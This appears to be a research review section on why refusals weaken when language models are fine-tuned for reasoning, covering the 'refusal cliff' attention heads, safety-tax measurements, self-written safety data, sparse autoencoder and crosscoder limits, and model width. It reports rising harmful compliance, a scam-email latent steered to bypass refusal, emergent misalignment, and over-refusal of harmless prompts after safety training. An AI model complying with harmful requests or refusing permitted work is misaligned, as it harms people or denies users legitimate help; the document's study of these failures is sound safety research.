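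Safety can fall even when a model gains almost no skill. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions with no harmful content. Harmful compliance rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model. GPQA accuracy fell by one point in the smaller model and rose by only two in the larger. Because the models gained so little skill, new skills are unlikely to have crowded out safety. The effect also varied between models, as the same data damaged reasoning in Ministral 3 3B without raising harmful compliance.

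Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether the damage to safety comes from the mathematics or from the chain of thought. They trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems, with either a long chain of thought followed by a tidy solution or the tidy solution alone. In all three models, compliance with harmful requests rose far more with the chain of thought. The trained models often justified helping, for example by deciding that a request was educational. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with the chain of thought, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training.

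Ren and colleagues suggest that long chains of thought teach a model to persist and work around obstacles, and that it then treats refusal as another obstacle. However, the two versions also taught different amounts of skill. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the largest Qwen3 model improved from 14.7% to 66.0% with the chain of thought but only to 17.0% without it. The weaker Qwen3-1.7B could help separate the effects of skill and style, because it learned to write at length from the same data but gained little or no skill. A rise in its harmful compliance would point to the style of the solutions.

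A comparison inside a single model is harder for the capacity view to explain. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a chain of thought, using the same weights. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found that it was less safe when it reasoned first. On questions about deception, its safety score was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.90 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the weights are the same, whatever produces the safer answers must still be in them. Long reasoning can't have erased it, though it might cause more interference by activating more features at once.

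Models can also be both good at reasoning and safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, although this may be because their developers gave them more safety training. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) reports that training on trick questions made models harder to jailbreak in most tests.

Reasoning training can also make models refuse more often. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that after supervised training on reasoning, models refused 82.7% of a set of short ethics questions, up from 0.5%, so they had become worse at judging when to refuse. It also found that supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation each made at least one aspect of trustworthiness worse.

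### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) looks for the point at which refusals fail. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, then used it to score every token from the start of a harmful request to the end of the model's reasoning. In models that often complied, the score rose and then levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning before the answer begins. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models had little or no cliff. When they cut the reasoning short and made a model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

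They traced the cliff to a small number of attention heads, the separate units of a layer's attention module. They applied the probe separately to each head's output at the closing tokens. A few heads, scattered through the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off about 3% of heads reduced harmful compliance from rates of 19% to 38% to below 10%. The researchers warn that this may damage other abilities, and that switching off too many heads can make a model's output collapse.

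The cliff supports the routing view. As in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the signal fails only just before the answer, here after lasting through a long chain of thought. A shortage of capacity can't easily explain that. Overlap could still contribute, because the heads that suppress refusals may also help with reasoning.

The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret. The probe learned to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers in everyday chat, so it may partly detect dangerous topics. A high score would then mean that the model had recognised the harm, not that it was about to refuse. That would still fit the routing view, which only requires that the model continue to recognise harm.

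Zhu and colleagues used separate probes for harm and refusal. After reasoning training, the harm probe was still about 98% accurate, but the refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In the middle and later layers, the directions for correct reasoning and refusal had a cosine similarity of about −0.13, so a push towards better reasoning was also a slight push away from refusing. Penalising movement along the refusal direction brought harmful compliance back down to 10.0% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger, but in the larger model the penalty worked partly by making long chains of thought rarer.

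Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, removed some of the reasoning ability from two models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They deleted the parts that mattered most for reasoning problems, sparing those that also mattered for safety examples. Refusals returned, whereas deleting a random 20% of the model made little difference. The researchers conclude that reasoning masks refusal without removing it. But their method protected the parts used for safety, and they chose the amount to delete by checking which version was safest. Random deletion that spared the same parts would have been a fairer comparison.

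To repair the cliff, Yin and colleagues trained on only the 700 safety examples, out of about 40,000, on which the refusal score fell furthest. This reduced harmful compliance in an 8-billion-parameter model from 32.0% to 5.0%. The model's score on a broad knowledge and reasoning exam fell by one point, a much smaller drop than safety training often causes.

### How large the safety tax is

The safety tax is the loss of ability that follows safety training. For reasoning, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as

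tax = *R*(before) − *R*(after), or zero if reasoning did not get worse

where *R* is the model's reasoning score before or after the safety training. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes. That definition assumes an answer to the question of whether the tax can be avoided.

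Huang and colleagues measured the tax by fine-tuning all the weights of their three reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same short thought followed by a refusal. SafeChain has long chains of thought that another reasoning model wrote.

| Model | GPQA: before | GPQA: after DirectRefusal | GPQA: after SafeChain | Harmful compliance: before | Harmful compliance: after DirectRefusal | Harmful compliance: after SafeChain |
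|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The first two rows look like a tradeoff between safety and reasoning, because the dataset that made the models safer also reduced their reasoning more. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, because SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by eight points without making it safer.

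Limited capacity also doesn't easily explain the size of the loss. Averaged over three reasoning tests, s1.1-32B scored 63.4% before safety training and 32.5% after safety training with DirectRefusal. The original chat model had scored 40.8%, so training on 1,000 near-identical refusals erased more than the whole gain from reasoning training. Such refusals are unlikely to need that much capacity. More probably, their short, fixed thoughts taught the model to stop reasoning at length.

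### Safety training that costs less

Several methods reduce the tax by training the model on text close to what it would have written itself. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite existing safety examples in its own words before training on them. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write the examples from scratch. They told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, discarded any response that a separate safety model rejected, and then trained the model on the rest without the added instruction.

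Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the model's own responses. Li, Si and colleagues trained the model so that its activations on harmful requests resembled those of their pruned version, while its activations on reasoning problems stayed close to the original model's.

The table compares each method with more conventional safety training of the same model. The studies used different tests, so figures can be compared only within a study.

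| Study and model | Safety training | Reasoning score | Unsafe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal examples | 57.8 → 18.5 | 61.7% → 0.5% |
| | The same examples, rewritten by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | 61.7% → 3.7% |
| Jia and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised examples | 49.24 → 47.54 | 74% → 41% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 49.24 → 49.68 | 74% → 34% |
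| Lee, Park and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | SafeChain examples | 74.5 → 73.9 | 38.2% → 43.7% |
| | Examples the model wrote | 74.5 → 77.2 | 38.2% → 9.6% |
| Li, Si and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SafeChain examples | 88 → 63 | 33% → 27% |
| | Matching activations | 88 → 87 | 33% → 0% |

Xie and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because they kept the requests and the number of examples the same. Rewriting the refusals cut the loss in reasoning accuracy from 39 points to 9 and reduced safety only slightly. In another test with 600 examples, reasoning accuracy was 29.0% when none of the examples were rewritten and 66.4% when all were. If refusing harmful requests used up a fixed amount of capacity, the wording of the refusals should have mattered much less.

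Xie and colleagues also trained the model with a low-rank correction like LoRA. With rewritten examples, its reasoning score rose slightly to 59.2, and only 1.3% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. But the same training with the original examples did not change safety at all. This comparison needs repeating because the result is odd, given that ten examples were enough to restore most refusals in another of their experiments.

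The advantage of reinforcement learning is less certain. Jia and colleagues' model was tested on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so the gap between 47.54 and 49.68 is about four questions. The order was reversed in Qwen3-8B, which scored 59.53 before safety training, 58.33 after reinforcement learning and 59.79 after supervised training. The results do show that a model can refuse far more harmful requests without a clear loss of reasoning ability. But one of their two safety tests only counts refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

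Supervised training doesn't have to weaken a model's abilities either. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports strong safety and intact general abilities after training on 1,000 examples that changed how the model organised its reasoning.

### Why a model's own words cost less

Lee, Park and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a safety filter accepts a share α of the answers a model would give to some request. Let *p* be the distribution of all its answers, *p*⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones, and *r* the distribution of answers in the training data, all of which the filter accepts. Then

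KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the left side is how far training has to move the model. The first term on the right is unavoidable because it depends only on how often the model already answers safely. The second is the extra distance from using answers from another source, and it is zero if the examples are a fair sample of the model's own safe answers.

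If the filter accepts half of a model's answers, the first term is 0.69. Suppose the training data contains refusals written by another model, and each is a hundred times more common there than among the first model's own safe answers. The second term then adds log 100, or 4.6, so most of the change would have nothing to do with safety.

This fits some of the experiments well. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee, Park and colleagues trained it on safety examples from a DeepSeek model of similar size. Fraser and colleagues had also found that training on a model's own answers did far less damage to safety.

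But how far safety examples are from a model's own writing does not by itself predict how much training on them will reduce its reasoning. STAR-1, a set of safety examples from a larger model, was much less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than examples it had written itself. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score was 64.9 before training, 65.0 after training on STAR-1, and 64.4 after training on its own examples instead.

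Safety and reasoning can also get worse together. Lee, Park and colleagues removed the chain of thought from refusals that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written, then trained the model on what was left. Its reasoning score was 64.1, compared with 67.6 after training on the full refusals, and its combined rate of harmful compliance and over-refusal was 33.7%, compared with 19.1%. If the two abilities were simply competing for capacity, a loss in one should have improved the other.

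### What a small remaining tax could mean

The loss ranges from 39 points to nothing depending on the training method, so it isn't a fixed result of limited capacity, though part of it could be. With rewritten examples, Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model still lost nine points, and a 32-billion-parameter version lost eight. In Lee, Park and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-0.6B lost one point even when trained on examples it generated itself. Limited capacity could explain these losses, but so could imperfect examples or ordinary forgetting.

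Safety training may also slightly weaken reasoning even when the measured tax is zero. Lee, Park and colleagues trained their models on answers to harmless requests as well as on refusals, and the harmless answers may have improved reasoning. Qwen3-4B's gain of 2.7 points could therefore combine a larger gain from those answers with a small loss from learning to refuse. Training a copy of the model on only the harmless requests and their answers would help separate the two effects.

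Reasoning scores also don't show whether safety training makes a model refuse harmless prompts (over-refusal). In Xie and colleagues' experiment with ten safety examples, unsafe responses fell from 61.7% to between 2% and 12%, depending on the dataset. But the model went from answering every harmless prompt in XSTest to answering only 30% to 52% of them. The increase in over-refusal also depends on the training method. When Qwen3-4B learned from its own examples, over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%.

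## What sparse autoencoder feature counts can and cannot show

The most direct test of the capacity view would be to count a model's safety features, teach it new skills and count again. Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of latents, but the length of that list is weak evidence of how many features the model has, because researchers choose the number of latents before training the autoencoder.

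### How researchers train an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of latent values *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The decoder has a direction *d*ᵢ for each latent and rebuilds the activation as *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

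The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active latents, so that the SAE rebuilds each activation from only a few. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest latent values for each activation. With this method, researchers choose *k* instead of λ, but they still choose the total number of latents.

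The training loss doesn't compare an SAE's latents with the features the model uses, so we can't learn the right number of latents from training. More latents generally allow a lower reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could rebuild each activation perfectly from a single latent, and we would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

The number of latents varies widely between SAEs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes SAEs with only 256 latents for activations of 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 and about 65,000 latents on the same small Qwen3 model. The larger SAE had about four times as many latents, but the number of features in the model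 was the same.

Counting only the latents that meet some criterion doesn't solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports between 4 and 78 latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, depending on the task and the type of SAE, and warns against comparing the raw counts. Even good scores on standard tests don't guarantee that latents match features. Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition cites SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

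### Millions of latents, and concepts still missing

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that SAEs could work on a large commercial model. The researchers trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Many latents were "dead", meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the SAE | Dead latents | Latents in use | Latents descended from the smallest SAE's "San Francisco" latent |
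|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows that a larger SAE can split one concept into several narrower ones. If the concept were dangerous chemistry instead of San Francisco, a count of safety latents would rise from 1 to 11 without any change in the model.

Templeton and colleagues found latents for security holes in code, deception, power-seeking, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. Several of these affected the model's behavior. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but it wrote a scam email when the researchers fixed the scam-email latent at ten times its highest observed value. Another latent, active on text about drugs, card theft and violence, contributed most to the word "cannot" in Claude's reply to a request for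 methamphetamine instructions. The researchers cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such latents, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

They also tested how complete the list of features was. Claude could name every London borough, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with their methods would take much more computing power than it took to train the model.

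Soon afterwards, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and changed the training method so that only 7% were dead. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power, so the SAE had lost information that GPT-4 uses to predict text. They also found that SAEs need more latents to reach the same error on larger models, so an SAE of fixed size misses more in a larger model.

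### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

How often a concept appears strongly affects whether an SAE has a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues tested this on 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE had a 50% chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

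If texts mention a particular poison once in 5 million tokens, the two smaller SAEs, with 1.0 and 2.7 million latents in use, would probably have no latent for it, while the largest would probably have one. The researchers estimate that an SAE would need around a billion latents in use to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain this by treating SAE training as a problem of sharing out latents. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of activations that contain feature *i*, *n*ᵢ the number of latents the SAE uses for it, and *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) the loss that remains when the feature is present. With *N* latents in total, training minimises

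Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), where Σᵢ *n*ᵢ = *N*

If every feature is either on or off, the first latent for a feature removes most of its loss and a second removes no more. The best use of *N* latents is then one for each of the *N* most common features. A larger SAE finds more features, in order of frequency, and misses any that are too rare.

### When common features absorb the latents

Some features take many values. For example, a model may represent the days of the week as different positions in a space of several dimensions. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the simplest feature of this kind. Each latent covered a large part of the circle when the SAE had 4 latents but only a small arc when it had 24, and the loss was slightly lower with 24. An SAE can therefore keep reducing its loss by dividing a common feature among more latents, and this can reduce the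 loss more than learning a rare feature would.

Suppose a common feature is present in 10% of activations, and its remaining loss with *n* latents is 1/√*n*. Going from 100 latents to 101 reduces that loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00005 averaged over all activations. A latent for a rare on-or-off feature, present in one activation in 100,000, can reduce the average loss by at most 0.00001. Adding a latent for the common feature therefore lowers the SAE's loss more, until that feature has about 290 latents.

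The general result depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss for each feature falls as *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as

features found ∝ *N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, using ten times as many latents yields only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a more extreme case, in which the most common feature took many values and all the others were on or off. An SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because nearly all of the other 97 million latents went to the most common feature.

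The researchers leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests that real SAEs don't. When the toy features also varied in strength, as real ones probably do, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. Latents that divide one feature finely should also have nearly identical directions, but the researchers found few such latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The simulation suggests that even a very large dictionary may contain far fewer features than its size implies, and SAEs miss rare features even without this effect.

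### When a safety latent is missing

A feature for an unusual kind of harm is likely to be rare in the text researchers use to train SAEs. That text may also lack the situations in which refusal features matter. Templeton and colleagues, for example, used no chat-format conversations, although much of the refusal signal lies at the chat template's tokens. SAEs are also more likely to miss weak features, because training minimises squared error and leaving out a weak feature adds little error. The refusal direction that Reblitz-Richardson studied in OLMo-3 is one such feature.

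These obstacles don't always prevent SAEs from finding refusal latents. He et al. trained their SAEs only on educational web text, yet found latents that pushed Qwen3 models towards refusing. But when a latent for some kind of harm is missing, the SAE may have failed to capture a concept that the model does represent. A combination of latents may also represent the concept. For example, Templeton et al. note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

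This matters most when researchers train a new SAE after each round of fine-tuning. Suppose they train one on a chat model's usual data, then teach the model to program and train a second SAE on mostly code. Poisons come up less often in the second SAE's training data, so the poison latent may disappear even if the model represents poisons exactly as before. This would look like crowding out in the model, although the competition happened inside the SAE.

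### Using the same dictionary before and after

Researchers can avoid that problem by applying the same SAE, unchanged, to the model before and after fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, and SAEs that Google released for it. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Training used 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. The table gives the cosine similarity between each copy and the original model on held-out examples of that copy's task, at an early and a late layer, using the largest SAEs (262,144 latents).

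| Training | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning. But we should expect part of the gap. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either one. Each latent also has a threshold below which its value is zero, so a small change in the activation can switch the latent on or off.

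To find the latents that had changed, Chopra then identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. Some directions caused unusually many flips. For each of these, Chopra examined the ten latents that flipped most often, and a language model sorted them into seven categories.

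Refusal training had 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The corresponding counts were 10 and 20 for mathematics, 10 and 10 for logical inference, and 10 and 50 for tool calling. Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly changes early layers.

The counts don't support that conclusion well. Chopra took exactly ten latents per direction, so the counts of 30 and 10 mean only that three directions qualified at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The three at layer 7 may have been included only by default. A direction qualified if its flips were more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, and if none qualified, Chopra took the top five. At layer 7, one direction explained 89.3% of the change from refusal training, and Chopra kept only enough directions to explain 90%. If that left three, none could have passed the threshold, because the largest of three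 numbers is never more than about 1.41 standard deviations above their mean, and all three would have been included. The similarities in the table also suggest the opposite conclusion, since refusal training changed the latents much more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

The categories are weak evidence about whether skills damage safety. Only 2 of the 30 latents that refusal training flipped at layer 7 were in the safety category, compared with 1 of 10 for mathematics and 1 of 10 for logical inference. A flip can mean that a latent switched on, so it isn't necessarily a loss. Chopra also tested the mathematics model on mathematics problems, so the study can't show what happened to its safety latents on harmful requests.

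The results also depended on dictionary size. For tool calling at layer 22, the share of flipped latents that seemed unrelated to any assistant skill fell from 42.5% with about 16,000 latents to 26% with 65,000 and 12% with 262,000. The same fine-tuning looks much less disruptive when measured with a larger SAE.

Any study with a fixed SAE needs a baseline for how often latents stop activating for ordinary reasons. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that a latent active on one input can be inactive on another with the same meaning. In Gemma models, many of these inactive latents were still weakly aligned with the activation, while in Mistral-7B almost all of them had clearly negative alignment. A safety latent that stops activating after fine-tuning is weak evidence of damage unless this happens more often than it does when someone rewords the request.

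A fixed SAE also has the same weakness as a frozen probe, because a latent can stop activating when its feature has moved in activation space but is still present. Some studies look only for increases in activity. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), for example, applies one SAE to a model that reads text and images, before and after training meant to make it more cautious, and focuses on the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most. This helps find what training added, but would miss anything it removed.

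### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder can follow a feature that moves. It gives each latent one value for a given input but a separate direction in each model, so researchers can compare the two directions and their lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using

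Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖*d*(chat)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / max(‖*d*(chat)‖, ‖*d*(base)‖))

A latent scores 1 if only the chat model has it, 0 if only the base model does, and 0.5 if its direction is equally long in both. The same formula could compare a chat model with a version that has learned a new skill. If the length of a safety latent's direction fell from 1 to 0.2, the latent would score 0.1, and Minder and colleagues would class it as belonging only to the earlier model.

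They showed that the standard crosscoder makes serious errors in this comparison. It found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but many were also present in the base model. One cause is the penalty on the lengths of directions, which can shrink a weak direction to zero even though the model still has the feature. The other is that the crosscoder may use different latents for the same concept in the two models. To detect these errors, the researchers measured how much each supposedly chat-only latent would help rebuild the base model's activations.

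The same errors could make a safety feature appear to have vanished after skill training when it had only weakened, or when the crosscoder now built it from other latents. Minder and colleagues largely fixed the problem by removing the penalty and keeping only the most active latents in each batch. With this crosscoder, they found several refusal latents that were specific to the chat model and responded to different reasons for refusing.

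Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a crosscoder uses its latents mostly for common features that both models share, because these reduce its error most. Narrow fine-tuning often produces small, rare changes, which contribute little to the error however much they affect behaviour. The researchers added a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models, and reserved 80% of the latents for such differences.

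Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten fine-tuned models. In one model with emergent misalignment, they found a latent that responded to apologies, refusals and ethical language, and adding or subtracting its direction changed the model's answers. A crosscoder can therefore find a safety-related latent that fine-tuning has affected. But the researchers examined only the three latents that differed most in each model, so their results don't show how many other safety features changed.

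### A count that nobody seems to have made

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted a language model's safety features as it learned one skill after another. In the closest study, Masip and colleagues trained a small image classifier four times, fitted a separate crosscoder to each run, and followed the five latents that mattered most for each task as the network learned the other tasks. They warn that their conclusions may depend on the crosscoder, since SAEs trained with different random seeds can find different features.

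Researchers could use the same design with a language model. They would choose the safety latents before the skill training begins, and confirm by intervention that each one affects refusals or judgements of harm. They would then fit one crosscoder to the original model and all its later versions, using the same text for every version. The text would include many harmful requests in the chat format, with rare kinds of harm well represented. Changes in each latent's length and overlap would be more useful than a count of latents, which can rise or fall when the crosscoder splits or merges them.

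A crosscoder study also needs a comparison group of latents for equally rare topics unrelated to safety, such as medieval coins. If new skills take capacity from whatever the new training doesn't use, these latents should shrink along with the refusal latents. If only the refusal latents shrank, a general shortage of capacity would be a poor explanation.

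## Do larger models have more room for safety?

If safety features get crowded out because a model lacks room, a larger model should lose less safety when it learns the same skills. Researchers can test this more easily than they can count features, because developers release many models in several sizes. But most studies that compare larger and smaller models vary width, number of parameters and amount of training together.

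### How overlap shrinks with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to store up to 10,240 features in a much narrower layer and then recover them. Some features were far more frequent than others. When a network kept only the most frequent features, its loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. Loss in networks that kept all the features in overlapping directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the layer's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

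The squared cosine between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*, so a typical overlap is about 1/√*m*. The loss in these networks comes mainly from squared overlaps, so doubling the width *m* halves the loss.

Rarer features had shorter vectors and overlapped more. The number of well-separated features grew roughly as *m*²/2, where *m* is the width. If language models followed the same rule, a layer would have about 8.4 million well-separated features at a width of 4,096 and 33.6 million at 8,192. A feature for a rare kind of harm could then overlap with others in the smaller model but be well separated in the larger one.

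Liu and colleagues also examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions that the output layer uses for them. As the width *m* grew, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m*^0.91. Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. How fast the loss falls with width also depends on the set-up. In another toy model, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found an exponent of 1.30, so doubling the width would cut the loss by 59%, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1.

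### What a wider layer does for one feature

Suppose a later layer reads a danger feature while 50 other features are active at strength 1. At a width of 4,096, each adds an error of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The errors partly cancel, so the typical total is √(50/4,096), or 0.11. Doubling the width to 8,192 lowers the total to 0.08.

If the danger feature has a strength of 1 and the later layer uses a cut-off of 0.5, the narrower model misses only about three harmful requests in a million, so extra width hardly matters. Extra width helps more when the feature is weak. With a strength of 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.15, the narrower model misses about 9% of harmful requests and the wider one about 3%.

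This assumes that the wider model has the same number of features active at once. Larger models probably learn more features, which may be why Gao and colleagues needed larger sparse autoencoders for larger models to reach the same reconstruction error. The extra features matter mainly if they increase the number active at once. If the wider model has 100 other features active instead of 50, the typical error is √(100/8,192), which is 0.11 again. Similarly, the toy networks' loss was roughly proportional to the number of active features.

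### Width is only part of size

A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. Developers usually increase both, so width grows much more slowly than the parameter count. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46. By that rule, a model with ten times as many parameters should be 2.9 times as deep but only 1.9 times as wide, and its typical overlap would be about 27% smaller.

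Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the contributions to a model's loss:

*L* = *a*/*τ*^(1/3) + *b*/*m* + *c*/*ℓ* + *L*₀

Here *τ* measures the amount of training, *m* is the width, *ℓ* is the number of layers, and *L*₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the data and the architecture. When developers divide their computing power optimally, the first three terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. Limited width then accounts for a third of the avoidable loss, so doubling the width alone would remove only a sixth of the avoidable loss. The depth term has a different origin. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes it to many layers doing similar work, so that their errors average out.

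Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, shows why width is a poor measure of capacity. Earlier experiments suggest that two models with the same number of parameters would perform about equally well even if one were twice as wide and had a quarter of the layers. If both learned the same features and divided them evenly among their layers, the wider model would have to fit four times as many features into each layer with only twice as many dimensions, so its features would be more crowded. The even division is doubtful, because transformers carry many features forward from layer to layer, but the example shows that extra width does not necessarily give each feature more room.

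How much a model can compute may depend more on its number of parameters than on its width. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that limits how many new features a network of fixed depth can compute from its input features. For certain families of logical functions, that number grows no faster than *m*²/log *m*, where *m* is the network's width. Going from a width of 4,096 to 8,192 raises the limit by a factor of about 3.7. A larger model might therefore refuse more reliably because it has more weights to compute refusals with, even if the smaller model had plenty of room to represent harm.

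### Bad training data in models of different sizes

The Gemma 2 models seem at first to support the capacity view. Minegishi and colleagues, who attribute emergent misalignment to overlapping features, fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma 2 on several kinds of bad data. The table shows how many misaligned answers each model gave.

| Training data | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
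| Insecure code | 97 | 63 | 6 |
| Incorrect health advice | 297 | 546 | 22 |
| Incorrect career advice | 419 | 503 | 14 |
| Incorrect legal advice | 347 | 538 | 28 |

The 27B model was by far the least affected, but the 9B model did worse than the 2B model on all three kinds of bad advice. A steady increase in room does not explain why the 9B model did worst. Training on correct advice did less damage as size increased, with 30 to 41 misaligned answers in the 2B model, 6 to 26 in the 9B model and none in the 27B model.

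The similarity between insecure-code and toxic latents fell from 0.209 to 0.173 and then 0.139 as the models grew. The three models have widths (*m*) of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608, so if similarity shrank as 1/√*m*, the second and third figures would be 0.168 and 0.148. The match is close, but it may be a coincidence, because the similarity between secure-code and toxic latents, which looks much more like chance overlap, did not fall at all.

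Google also trained the larger models on more text: about 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. We also can't tell from the counts of misaligned answers whether the 27B model learned the bad data as thoroughly as the others. If it learned less, we would expect it to give fewer misaligned answers regardless of its capacity.

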